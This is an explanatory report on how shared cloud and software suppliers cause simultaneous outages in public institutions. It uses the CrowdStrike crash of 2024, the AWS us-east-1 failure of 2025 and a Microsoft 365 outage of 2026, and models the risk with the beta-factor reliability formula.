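# Cloud and software-supply outages as common-mode failures in public institutions

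## What a common-mode failure is and why public institutions are exposed

On 12 November 2026, the court system of the US state of Maine warned that requests for protection orders sent by email might not have arrived. A protection order is a judge's command to one person to keep away from another, and people who ask for one may need it the same day. The cause was a failure of Microsoft 365, a package of email and office software, across much of the world. In *How the Microsoft outage impacted courts and governments*, Lotz (2026) collected similar reports from elsewhere: a criminal trial in Manchester was delayed, British police forces asked people to telephone instead of filling in online forms, and staff in the US Congress waited for their email to come back.

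These bodies have separate staffs, budgets and legal duties, but they were disrupted at the same time because they had bought the same service. This is a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate systems fail together from one shared cause. Two other recent outages were of the same kind. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and in October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, took down services that depended on one group of its data centres. Public institutions are now adding another shared service, artificial intelligence that they rent from outside companies. How much of a state could stop at once, and whether AI increases that amount, depends on what the institutions share.

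Other kinds of failure can look like common-mode failures from outside. Independent failures have unrelated causes, so one does not make another more likely. A burst pipe might flood a hospital's server room on the day that a police database crashes, but such coincidences quickly become rarer as the number of institutions involved grows. In a cascade, the load or the fault passes from one part to the next. When a common-mode failure takes down police forces' online forms, for instance, people telephone instead, and if the extra calls then swamped the emergency lines, that second failure would be a cascade. When a single institution breaks down, its own users may be worse off than in any of these cases, but neighbouring institutions still work and can help.

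Reliability engineers have studied shared causes of failure since the 1970s, mainly because of nuclear power, and more often use the term "common-cause failures". Rausand and Lundteigen, in a set of teaching slides titled *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that the field still has no generally accepted definition, and they treat common-mode failures as a subcategory. For institutions that lose the same service at the same moment, the two terms cover the same events. The slides divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic fault, whose correction would have prevented the failure. The coupling factor is what the affected systems have in common that exposes them all to the root cause, such as the same software or location. In November 2026 the root cause lay inside Microsoft, and the coupling factor was that courts, police and legislators all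 used Microsoft for their email. An institution can do little about the root cause but has some say over the coupling factor.

### Disruption and paralysis

A simultaneous failure may be a nuisance or a danger, depending on what the institutions can still do. An institution is disrupted if it works more slowly or less well but still performs its core functions in time, and paralyzed if it cannot perform one of them within the time that law or safety requires. That time is minutes for an ambulance, perhaps a day for a protection order, and months for most civil suits.

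By that test, most of what happened in November 2026 was disruption. *Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue* (Caffrey, 2026) reports that first responders in the Phoenix area kept going out to emergency calls while their departments' email was down. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that the UK Supreme Court received no emails but its online portal and contact forms still worked, and that Baltimore described its services as normal apart from late email. One congressional staffer wrote that the legislative branch was "currently paralyzed", but it was not paralyzed in the stricter sense, since Lotz describes stalled communication rather than a missed vote or statutory deadline.

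Maine is harder to classify because its alert left open whether any request had been lost. Gissou Nia, who directs the Atlantic Council's Strategic Litigation Project, told Lotz that courts can extend ordinary deadlines, but that if a request for urgent relief is lost, somebody may already have left the country or emptied an account. If email was an applicant's only way to reach the court and the order came too late, the court was paralysed in that function, even if every courtroom was open. If the applicant could also telephone or go to the counter, the court was only disrupted. Shay Cleary, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, told Lotz that courts typically have manual back-up plans. That makes disruption more likely, but does not settle the question for an applicant who emailed a request and waited.

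### Five institutions and one supplier

A calculation shows why institutions accept shared suppliers and what they give up. Suppose a court, a police force, a hospital, a council and a parliament each run their own computer system. Each system is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, independently of the others. The chance that all five are down at a given moment is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion, which comes to about three thousandths of a second a year.

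Now all five move to one shared service that is ten times as reliable, down only 0.1% of the time. Each institution is better off individually, because it loses under nine hours a year instead of 88. But all five lose the same hours, so the time they are all down together rises ten-million-fold.

Real institutions mostly sit somewhere between. They keep some systems of their own, yet those systems have parts in common, and a fraction of their failures is therefore shared. Engineers call that fraction beta (β). In the beta-factor model, which K.N. Fleming introduced in 1975, β is the share of one system's failures that come from a common cause. If shared and separate failures take equally long to repair, β is also the shared part of the downtime. With each institution down for a fraction *q* of the year, all five are down together for roughly

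β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)⁵

of the time. The second term is the old coincidence of independent failures and is practically nothing. The first term dominates even when β is small.

| Arrangement | Each institution down, per year | All five down together | At least one down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, no shared causes | 88 hours | 0.003 seconds | 429 hours |
| Separate systems, 1% of downtime shared | 88 hours | 53 minutes | 426 hours |
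| Separate systems, 10% of downtime shared | 88 hours | 8.8 hours | 396 hours |
| One shared service, ten times as reliable | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |

In the third row, five institutions run their own systems, but a tenth of their downtime comes from something they share. They are all down together for as long as they would be if they had moved to the single service, and each is down for another 79 hours on its own. Owning their servers gives them very little protection from simultaneous outages if the servers all run the same security software.

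For industrial safety equipment, Rausand and Lundteigen give the β ranges in the international standard IEC 61508 as 0.5% to 5% for controllers and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. An older checklist from 1987 reaches 30% for a design with the worst marks on every point. These figures describe equipment whose designers tried to keep the causes of failure separate. Courts and hospitals that buy the same email service have made no such effort to avoid failing together, so a figure above the industrial range would not be surprising. However, the beta-factor model assumes that every system fails whenever the shared cause strikes, and a few institutions will have bought a different service, which points to a lower figure.

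Outages come in lumps, which yearly averages hide. Lotz counted about 22 hours between Microsoft's first notice of the November 2026 problem and its report of encouraging progress, as many hours as a service that is down 0.1% of the time loses in two and a half years. By the simplest measure, total institution-hours lost, the shared service does far better, losing 44 a year against 438 for the five separate systems. But the separate systems' 438 hours each affect one institution, while the shared service has 8.8 hours a year with all five down. Sharing is therefore worse only if an hour with all five down does more than fifty times the harm of an hour with one down.

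### The layers an office relies on

A modern office depends on several suppliers, and the failure of any necessary one stops work such as a court clerk's arranging of an urgent hearing.

A clerk's laptop runs an operating system, usually Windows, and security software that watches for attacks. The security software has such deep access to the machine that a defect in it can stop the machine from starting. Its maker sends updates to customers everywhere, often within hours, because attackers move fast. A court and an airport with nothing else in common can therefore fail on the same morning, as they did after CrowdStrike's update.

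When a clerk signs in, an identity service checks who the clerk is and which files and programs the clerk may open. If that service fails, the clerk can't reach programs that are still working. The same company often supplies the identity service, email, calendar, shared documents and video calls. Microsoft had more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions to its 365 services at the start of 2026, according to KSL's *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider* (2026).

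The court's case files may well be stored in a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company runs as a unit. A shared region is harder to see, because a court may buy its case-management program from one firm and a hospital its appointment system from another, and neither may know that both firms rent machines in the same region. The AWS outage of 2025 affected many organisations this way, through their suppliers.

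The laptop needs a working network and a name lookup to reach any of these services. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as a court's web address into the numerical address that computers use. If the lookup fails, the clerk cannot reach the server even if it is running normally.

The newest layer is AI inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer a request, such as transcribing a hearing or summarising a long file. The model normally runs on the supplier's machines, not the clerk's laptop, and depends on the layers below it. In its 2025 decision on the cloud market, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) observed that cloud services underpin the development and deployment of AI models, and that Microsoft, AWS and Google are all strong suppliers of the specialised computing that AI needs. KSL reports that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had trouble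 connecting to Microsoft 365 tools during the Microsoft outage.

Because the clerk needs every layer, the downtime adds up. If five layers are each down 0.1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, the clerk is unable to work for about 44 hours a year, compared with about nine for a single layer. Using different suppliers at one layer also gives only limited protection. Two courts that use different cloud companies but the same identity service will both stop when that service fails. AI inference counts as one of these layers only for tasks that staff can no longer do without it.

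### Why public bodies bought from the same few suppliers

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) is the fullest official account of the market. In 2024, Microsoft and AWS each held 30–40% of the market for cloud infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networking) across the UK and the European Economic Area. Google held 5–10%, and every other provider held less. The CMA expected Microsoft and AWS to keep their lead, and found that they appear to be the largest cloud providers to the British public sector.

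*Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports figures on public bodies compiled by the trade magazine Computer Weekly. In 2023/24, 95% of central and local public bodies spent money with hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run global networks of cloud data centres. The share was 99% of more than 1,100 organisations when software that runs on those companies' platforms was included. Hyperscalers or their resellers received £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion that went to major technology suppliers.

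These numbers measure how widespread dependence is, but they are a much weaker guide to how heavily each institution depends on its suppliers. A council that rents a little storage counts the same as one that keeps everything in the cloud. Two AWS customers may also use different regions. Market share is evidence of a coupling factor, but estimating β would require data on which functions run on which parts of which supplier's service.

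Each institution had mostly good reasons for buying this way. The CMA found that large providers have lower average costs and that customers value the range of services only the biggest can offer. Security was another reason. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) describes outdated and insecure systems as common across the public sector, and a small council that moves from its own ageing server to a large cloud company hands much of the patching to full-time specialists. The committee also wants the public sector to have more of the right staff for digital work. An organisation that cannot hire engineers will tend to buy services from companies that employ them.

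Procurement rules did not stop the convergence. British public buyers generally have to put contracts out to competitive tender, and the CMA encourages the government to keep monitoring the results. But buyers normally compare bids for their own institution's contract, without considering how many neighbouring institutions already depend on the likely winner. Five careful buyers can therefore each make the best choice for their own institution and together end up with the arrangement in the last row of the table.

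Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year, the CMA found. Providers charge fees for moving data out, their services differ in ways that make substitution difficult, and staff who know one cloud often do not know another. Microsoft's licensing gives its customers another reason to stay. The CMA concluded that they face worse terms on price or quality when they run certain Microsoft programs on a rival's cloud than on Microsoft's own. Large customers sometimes use several clouds, but most of their spending goes to one. Computer Weekly's coverage of the committee's report also attributes the public sector's dependence to proprietary software and complex, opaque contracts.

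The CMA's inquiry recommended that the authority consider special regulatory powers over Microsoft and AWS. Stan reports that the authority has since settled for voluntary commitments from the companies. Both approaches address competition, which only partly overlaps with resilience. Lower switching costs would make it easier for a hospital to leave a supplier, but would give it no reason to choose a different supplier from the one the local police force uses.

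The British government lacks the records to work out how exposed it is. It spends over £14 billion a year on digital services, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee (2025) said at a hearing. Yet in October 2026 it replied to *Rewiring the state* that its financial systems do not allow it to publish annual figures for spending on digital transformation by department and public body. The Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) records that answer, along with a promise to develop a strategy against lock-in. Three weeks later, with email still failing, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, complained in the committee's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026) that ministers also could not say with whom they were spending the money. Without at least this information, nobody can estimate β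 for the British state, even roughly.

### Why simultaneity matters more for institutions than for shops

Fifty was the threshold in the five-institution example: sharing is a bad bargain if an hour with everyone down is more than fifty times as harmful as an hour with one down. For shops it is hard to get there. When one shop's tills fail, the customer goes next door. When every shop's tills fail for an afternoon, most customers come back the next day, and the total loss is not far from the sum of the separate losses. (A payment failure of several days would be another matter.)

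Public institutions depend more heavily on one another. They back each other up in an emergency. A hospital that cannot admit patients sends them to the next hospital, and a police force in trouble borrows officers from its neighbour. Many services also pass through several institutions. A protection order needs a court to grant it and usually police to enforce it, and a prescription needs a surgery to send it and a pharmacy to receive it. KSL reports that the November outage threatened the email link between surgeries and pharmacies in Britain, and that pharmacists warned of delays. The bodies that coordinate a response also need to reach the other institutions. New York City's emergency management department had to tell residents that city agencies might be slow to answer.

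Institutions also check each other's power. Courts review detentions, legislatures question ministers, and both depend on documents arriving in time. Lotz gives an example from the November outage, when Joyce Beatty, a member of Congress, was suing over President Trump's takeover of the Kennedy Center, a national arts venue. Government lawyers asked the court for more time because the outage had kept them from coordinating, and Beatty's side acknowledged that it had been affected too. One supplier's fault had slowed both sides of a legislator's case against the executive.

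The worst result was a request for an extension. But an outage seldom stops every branch of government equally, so it can give one branch an advantage over another. Officials can carry out an order they already have on paper, such as a deportation order, while the application to block it is stuck in a mail queue. They may need only a van and a list of names, while the body that could stop them needs working communications before a fixed deadline.

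But public institutions have defences that shops lack. Judges can extend most deadlines, emergency services take calls by telephone, and the British government said during the outage that it had robust contingency plans. If a failure lasts a few hours, the harm from simultaneous failure probably stays well under the threshold. That harm grows with every hour of an outage, as statutory time limits run out and staff working on paper fall behind. It also depends on whether the fallback is independent of the system that failed. Lotz reports that in some of the American cities that lost their email in November 2026, the outage also affected the telephones.

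## Shared software updates: the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike's customers owned and ran their computers separately, but they all used a program that CrowdStrike could change on every machine at once. The timing matters as much as the shared program, because if each institution chose its own day to install updates, a defect would affect them at different times and the first one affected could warn the others.

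At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small, faulty update to the Windows computers that its software protects. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, compares the failure with an outage at the telephone company AT&T five months earlier. A faulty update caused both, but AT&T was updating its own network, while CrowdStrike was updating its customers' computers.

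The 8.5 million affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the failure did so much damage because CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, many of which run critical services. Its website listed 41 US states as users, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024). Among airlines, the damage closely followed CrowdStrike's customer list. Southwest and Alaska Airlines, which did not use CrowdStrike, each cancelled fewer than six flights, while Delta and its regional affiliates cancelled more than 1,100, according to Newsday's *Internet outage latest* (2024), a collection of Associated Press reports from the day.

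### How a missing value crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer. The sensor watches for events such as programs starting or files changing, and blocks what looks like an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor runs there so that it can see activity across the whole system, stop malicious programs directly, and load early enough during Windows startup to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do. But a failure in the kernel can bring down the whole computer, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and carry on.

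CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between those releases it sends out content files, which define the suspicious behaviour the existing program looks for. In July 2024 it did not stage these files, so even a cautious customer who stayed a version behind could receive new content immediately. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that the files contain configuration data, not code, and are meant for responding quickly to new threats. Sending them to a well-tested program without staging probably seemed a small risk.

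The fault dated from 28 February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added detection of attacks through named pipes, which programs on a Windows computer use to pass data to one another. When a program created a named pipe, the sensor checked a list of values describing the event against patterns in a content file. The pattern definition specified 21 values, but the code that assembled the list supplied only 20.

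The mismatch did no harm as long as no pattern needed the 21st value. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in that position, as did the four patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look the value up. The latent defect remained on customers' machines for almost five months, and each trouble-free release made the next one look safer. CrowdStrike's preliminary review lists the earlier successes among the company's reasons for releasing the July file.

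On 19 July CrowdStrike added two patterns, one of which required a specific 21st value. A program that checked the file before release let it through because the program was written as if the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and read past the end of the list. It then used the data there as a memory address, which was invalid. The sensor's code did not compare the requested position with the length of the list, a check that could have caught the mistake. Because the faulty read happened in the kernel, Windows crashed.

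Either of two ordinary precautions would have prevented the outage: a single test with a real value in the 21st position, or a correct count in the checking program. A staged rollout would have let the defect through but limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million affected computers and waited, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

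Computers that were switched off or offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected. In the US the file went out at night, when many office computers are off but hospitals and emergency call centres are operating, so the timing probably shifted the harm towards institutions that never close.

Machines that had received the file kept it on their disks, so after a crash they restarted, loaded the sensor, read the file again and could crash again before downloading the corrected version. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT* describes how a technician then had to restart each such machine in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and remove the file by hand.

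Sources disagree about how many machines needed manual repair. TechTarget describes it as necessary for each device. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024), published four days after the failure, says that most customers could restart their machines, which then fetched the corrected file. Both could happen, because a restarted machine recovered only if it downloaded the file before crashing again. But the slow recovery suggests that manual repair was common. At US Citizenship and Immigration Services, at least 5,000 workstations went down, and a source close to the matter thought repairs might take more than a week, according to SC Media's *More US agencies report CrowdStrike outage-related disruptions*. On 29 July, ten days after the failure, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows sensors online again.

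### Courts

Maryland closed its courts to the public for the day. Maryland Judiciary's *Maryland courts closing to public due to worldwide Microsoft outage* (2024) announced that every clerk's office was also closed, but the courts would remain open for emergency matters. If people with urgent requests could get through, even this statewide closure did not stop the courts' work entirely.

In Massachusetts, the effects varied by courthouse. NBC10 Boston reported that the state's Trial Court was a CrowdStrike customer and that about half of the judiciary's workstations went down. Recording systems failed in several courthouses, which delayed some sessions. Norfolk County Superior Court, outside Boston, rescheduled all of Friday's cases.

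New York's court employees arrived to find desktop computers unusable across the system, but the courts' spokesman said that in-person work in the courthouses had not yet been significantly disrupted (Zaretsky, *Blue Screens of Death*, 2024). There were some delays, and a hearing in the criminal case against the film producer Harvey Weinstein began 90 minutes late. In Los Angeles, the courthouses stayed open, but the court postponed that day's remote appearances (Daily Journal, *California courts significantly impacted by global IT outage*, 2024).

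Elsewhere the failure was little more than an inconvenience. The public in Kansas lost online access to court records, but the servers were running again by Friday afternoon. Alaska's court technicians worked overnight and repaired every workstation and server within 12 hours, and hearings went ahead. None of these accounts describes a court that failed to deal with an emergency, but most were written on the day of the failure, when a missed deadline might not yet have been noticed.

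### Emergency calls

An emergency call centre has to receive a call, record it, choose a crew and dispatch it. The CrowdStrike failure broke different steps in different places.

Callers to 911, the US emergency number, still reached an operator in Phoenix and in Portland, Oregon. But the computer-aided dispatch systems that staff use to log calls and assign crews failed, and the Congressional Research Service reports that staff in both cities worked manually. Portland's dispatchers tracked calls with pen and paper for a few hours. The city's mayor declared an emergency because the failure affected 266 of the city's 487 computer systems. In Columbus, Ohio, firefighters could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles, and police could not look up licence plates from theirs.

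A failure to receive calls is more dangerous. Alaska's state troopers warned that 911 systems were not working correctly, and police in Middletown, Ohio, said calls were not arriving. Both published alternative numbers, which help only callers who have seen the notice. According to ABC News' *Internet outage latest*, the sheriff's office in Marion County, Iowa, warned that 911 calls might go to neighbouring counties, which would pass them back. This works only if the neighbours' systems are still running.

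New Hampshire's 911 service came closest to paralysis. Just after 1 a.m., its call-takers could see calls on their screens but could not answer them. *New Hampshire 911 Determines Cause of Outage* (2024), from the state's Division of Emergency Services and Communications, reports that a backup system was receiving calls normally by 3:30 a.m. and that the main system was back at about 4 a.m. The division says staff quickly called back the people whose calls they had been unable to answer, but a callback does not help someone who can no longer pick up the phone. The division also gives no waiting times, which are needed to judge whether the outage amounted to disruption or paralysis for a service that has to respond within minutes.

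All these fallbacks relied on the telephone networks. Landline and mobile calls still worked, although some telephone companies used CrowdStrike and had trouble with their business systems. In England, the 999 number for ambulances was unaffected.

### Hospitals

Most hospitals in the reports kept emergency care going and postponed less urgent care. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff switched to paper records, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* (2026). It cancelled all scheduled nonurgent surgery, procedures and visits for the day but kept its emergency departments open. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, paused the start of any procedure that required anaesthesia. HCA Healthcare, which runs 188 hospitals, expected no effect on its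 ability to provide care.

A team led by researchers at the University of California San Diego measured the effect across many hospitals using internet scans from before, during and after the failure, and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in July 2025. They sent requests at regular intervals to hospital systems that face the public internet and noted which ones stopped responding. These included both ordinary internet addresses and FHIR endpoints, where outside software can request health records in a standard format. The sample consisted of hospitals that used Epic, an electronic records system, and had at least one public endpoint.

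Of 2,232 such hospitals, 759 (34%) lost at least one service on 19 July. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) breaks down the 1,098 services that stopped responding: 239 were patient-facing, such as image viewers and patient portals, 169 supported hospital operations and 58 supported research. The researchers could not classify the others, or judged them irrelevant to the hospital's ongoing services; these made up more than half of the total. The median downtime was about five hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, but 43 services were out for more than 48 hours. The study did not look at harm to patients.

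CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". It objected that the researchers had not checked whether the unresponsive systems ran Windows or had CrowdStrike installed, had not confirmed the outages with the hospitals, and had ignored an unrelated failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Azure failure began on 18 July and cut customers off from services in the central US for about half a day. These objections weaken the claim that CrowdStrike caused all 759 disruptions. They matter less to the finding that services at hundreds of hospitals stopped responding on the same day, although the researchers acknowledged that a system may fail to respond for reasons other than downtime.

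The method can also miss disruption, because a scan from outside cannot detect a crashed computer on a ward. It probably could not detect most of the 45,000 machines at Mass General Brigham. The researchers add that services in the cloud or behind firewalls are harder to measure. The true number of hospitals that CrowdStrike disrupted could therefore be lower or higher than 759, and the 34% figure should not be applied to hospitals outside the sample.

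### What decided who stopped

Whether an institution could keep working depended on whether it needed the crashed computers to do the work or only to record it. A New York judge could hold a hearing while the desktops were down, but Texas closed all its driver's licence offices because issuing a licence depends on the state's computer records. Operators in Phoenix could still talk to callers and write down what they said, while those in New Hampshire needed the computer to pick up the call.

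Falling back on paper has limits even where it works. A court whose recording equipment is down may have to wait even with the judge, lawyers and witnesses in the room, because it needs a record of what they say. Paper also leaves work for later. Mass General Brigham had to rush to update its electronic records once its computers were running again.

The length of the disruption depended largely on how many people could repair machines. If each computer took a technician 15 minutes, a team of 20 would need about eight working days to repair 5,000 workstations and about 14 weeks to repair 45,000. Alaska's courts recovered overnight because their staff could get to every machine in 12 hours. Knowing how to repair the machines was less of a problem. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that provides security services to state and local governments, emailed repair instructions to its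 customers at about 3 a.m. Eastern time, according to its *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*. That was about an hour and a half after CrowdStrike withdrew the file, and before most offices had opened.

Extra technicians were hard to find on 19 July because neighbouring institutions and the contractors' other customers needed the same people. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and experts to work with customers, but 8.5 million machines were affected. A common-mode failure can therefore last longer at each institution than the same fault would if it struck that institution alone.

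Organizations that did not use CrowdStrike could also be affected through their suppliers. *Update on Impact of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), from Boston College, explains that the college was not a customer but a few of its suppliers were affected. The problems were minor. One supplier, whose software holds the college's residence hall records, reported interruptions for some North American customers, but the college was not among them at the time. The risk is greater when a supplier's system is essential. Most family doctors' practices in England had problems that day because the failure disrupted an appointment and patient record system used across the health service, which a practice can lose even if its own computers do not run Falcon.

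### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

Within weeks, CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and began testing every new pattern instead of relying on the test of the first. These repairs address the root cause of this crash but do little about other, undiscovered defects.

Other changes reduce the damage an unknown defect could do. CrowdStrike now sends content files to successive groups of machines and checks for problems before continuing. Customers can set a later schedule for their most important computers or keep them on a particular version of the content. By July 2025, the sensor could also detect that a machine was crashing repeatedly and put it into safe mode without human help, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). If this works in a large failure, it will remove much of the wait for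 technicians. However, delaying content updates also delays protection against the newest attacks.

Microsoft started the Windows Resiliency Initiative four months after the failure and said it would require security companies to release updates gradually. According to CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services*, Microsoft also planned to make a tool called quick machine recovery generally available in summer 2025. The tool lets a Windows computer that cannot start properly look for a repair online.

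The most ambitious change is to move security software out of the kernel, so that a crash in it need not crash Windows. Selected security companies were due to receive a private preview of the necessary platform in July 2025, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). In March 2026, CIO Dive reported doubts about whether security products could work as well outside the kernel. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows expert, said that software there detected a new program only after it had started, perhaps too late to stop a quick attack. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, pointed out that malware could also tamper with such software more easily.

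Microsoft released the platform for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* says that security products outside the kernel can use it to be notified of relevant events and block them, which partly answers Yosifovich's objection. Falcon is due to support the platform in the first quarter of 2027, but CrowdStrike describes it as a way to "augment" its kernel protection, not to replace it. A defect in Falcon's remaining kernel code could therefore still crash a computer, and for now the staged release of content files does more than the platform does to prevent computers at many institutions from crashing at once. The platform also creates a new shared dependence, because eight security products, including Falcon and Microsoft's own Defender, are due to use it. A defective change to the platform could therefore affect institutions that had deliberately chosen different security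 suppliers.

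## Shared cloud regions and data centres: the AWS outage of October 2025

A tax office, a weather agency and a patent office may use software from different companies, updated on different days, and still fail together if their programs run in the same place, or run in different places but are controlled from a single place. Both kinds of failure happened on 20 October 2025, when a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted customers around the world for about 15 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Says All Cloud Services Restored After 15-Hour Outage* (2025).

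The fault began in us-east-1, AWS's oldest and largest cloud region, in Northern Virginia. Each AWS region has several availability zones, which AWS describes as physically separated and isolated, so a fire or power cut in one should leave the others working. The October fault reached every zone in us-east-1 because programs in all of them looked up the same database under the same name.

### How two programs emptied an address record

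The database was DynamoDB, which AWS rents to customers and also uses to run many of its own services. A program that needs DynamoDB looks up the database's name in the DNS and receives the addresses of load balancers, which spread requests across servers. The set of load balancers changes constantly as traffic grows and machines fail, so software updates the DNS records automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published three days after the outage, explains how that software deleted every address.

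One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan, which lists load balancers and the share of traffic each should receive. Another, the Enactor, puts plans into effect by changing the DNS records. AWS ran a copy of the Enactor in each of three availability zones, so that updates would continue if a zone failed. The copies worked independently, but they all changed the same records. The failure then took five steps:

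1. One Enactor started to apply a plan. It checked that the plan was newer than the one in force, which was true at the time, but then met unusually long delays as it worked through the records.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every record.
3. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
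4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It did not check the plan's age again.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although that plan was now in force. Its addresses disappeared with it and left the record empty.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The defect was latent until the timing of these steps triggered it. From 06:48 UTC, any program that looked up DynamoDB in us-east-1 received no address and could not connect.

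Deleting a plan that was in force left the system in an inconsistent state, and none of the three Enactors could apply a new plan, which would normally have refilled the record. Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS and had restored all the records manually by 09:25. Running three Enactors protected the region against the loss of a zone, but it also made the race condition possible, since a single Enactor would have applied its plans one after another.

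AWS calls the combination of events unlikely, but outsiders can't easily judge how unlikely because its summary leaves out some of the causes. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely asks why one Enactor was so slow, why the clean-up removed every address, and whether the same race condition had happened before.

### Why the repair did not end the outage

AWS divides the outage into three overlapping periods, which are converted here from Pacific time.

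| What failed in us-east-1 | Time on 20 October (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| New connections to DynamoDB | 06:48–09:40 | 2 h 52 min |
| Launches of new virtual servers | 09:25–17:36 (some new servers had connection problems until 20:50) | 8 h 11 min |
| Connections through some network load balancers | 12:30–21:09 | 8 h 39 min |

AWS customers rent virtual servers that run on AWS's physical machines. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine, a temporary record that it must renew by checking the machine every few minutes. Those checks depend on the DynamoDB database, so the leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running carried on normally, but AWS could not start new ones on machines whose leases had expired.

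When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that renewals timed out before it could complete them, and every retry made the queue longer. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this. At 11:14 they limited the incoming work and began selectively restarting the program's computers. This cleared the queues, and by 12:28 every machine had a lease again.

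New servers could now start, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed to communicate. The system that checks the health of load balancers began using some of these servers before their settings arrived. Its checks failed even where the equipment was healthy, so it repeatedly removed that equipment from service and put it back when the next check succeeded. These changes overloaded the checking system and triggered automatic failover, which is meant to switch traffic from a failed system to a substitute but here took working capacity out of service. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 16:36, which brought the healthy equipment back into service.

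Inside AWS, the outage became a cascade, and most of its length came from the consequences of the empty record. Customers experienced it as a common-mode failure because they all lost the same supplier's services on the same day. The disruption came at different times of day in different countries. In Britain, the DynamoDB failure lasted from 7:48 to 10:40 a.m. On the US east coast, it was over before 6 a.m., but the load balancer errors lasted from 8:30 a.m. until just after 5 p.m., almost exactly office hours.

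The pause between these failures made the first announcements of recovery misleading. AWS reported recovery across most of the affected services at around 6 a.m. Eastern time, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). The University of North Carolina, a public university with many systems and suppliers in the region, marked its incident as resolved at 7:39 a.m., according to its *Major AWS Outage (US-East)* (2025). The load balancer errors began 51 minutes later. An institution that had sent staff back to their normal systems after these announcements might have needed its manual procedures again by mid-morning.

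### Why a fault in Virginia affected other countries

A British institution can keep its data and servers in the UK region that AWS has operated since 2016, but it can still depend on us-east-1, the AWS region in Virginia. Most cloud services have a control plane, which creates, configures and directs resources, and a data plane, which does the customers' work. AWS runs the control planes for several of its worldwide services in us-east-1.

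The most important of these services checks permissions for every operation on AWS. Its control plane, where administrators change permissions, is in Northern Virginia and serves all commercial regions. AWS sends copies of the permissions to each region. If the Virginia region fails, a server in London can still check permissions against its local copy, but an administrator may be unable to add users or change their permissions. AWS's notices during the outage, which Sayer quoted in Network World, listed these updates among the global features that were failing.

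The separation between the two planes is meant to protect running systems, and it mostly did, but a recovery plan that relies on the control plane can still fail. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* warns customers against plans that need new resources or changed settings during a failure. For example, creating a storage container in any commercial region requires a check in Virginia that the name is not already taken. An institution that planned to build a substitute system in London when the original failed could have found that doing so depended on systems in Virginia.

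The separation between regions failed in some cases. Redshift, an AWS service for analysing large amounts of data, had a defect that made it rely on the Virginia region when certain users ran a query, so those users were locked out in every region for about an hour and a half. Some customers could not sign in to the management console in other regions. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account check then stopped legitimate customers from opening support cases for almost three hours.

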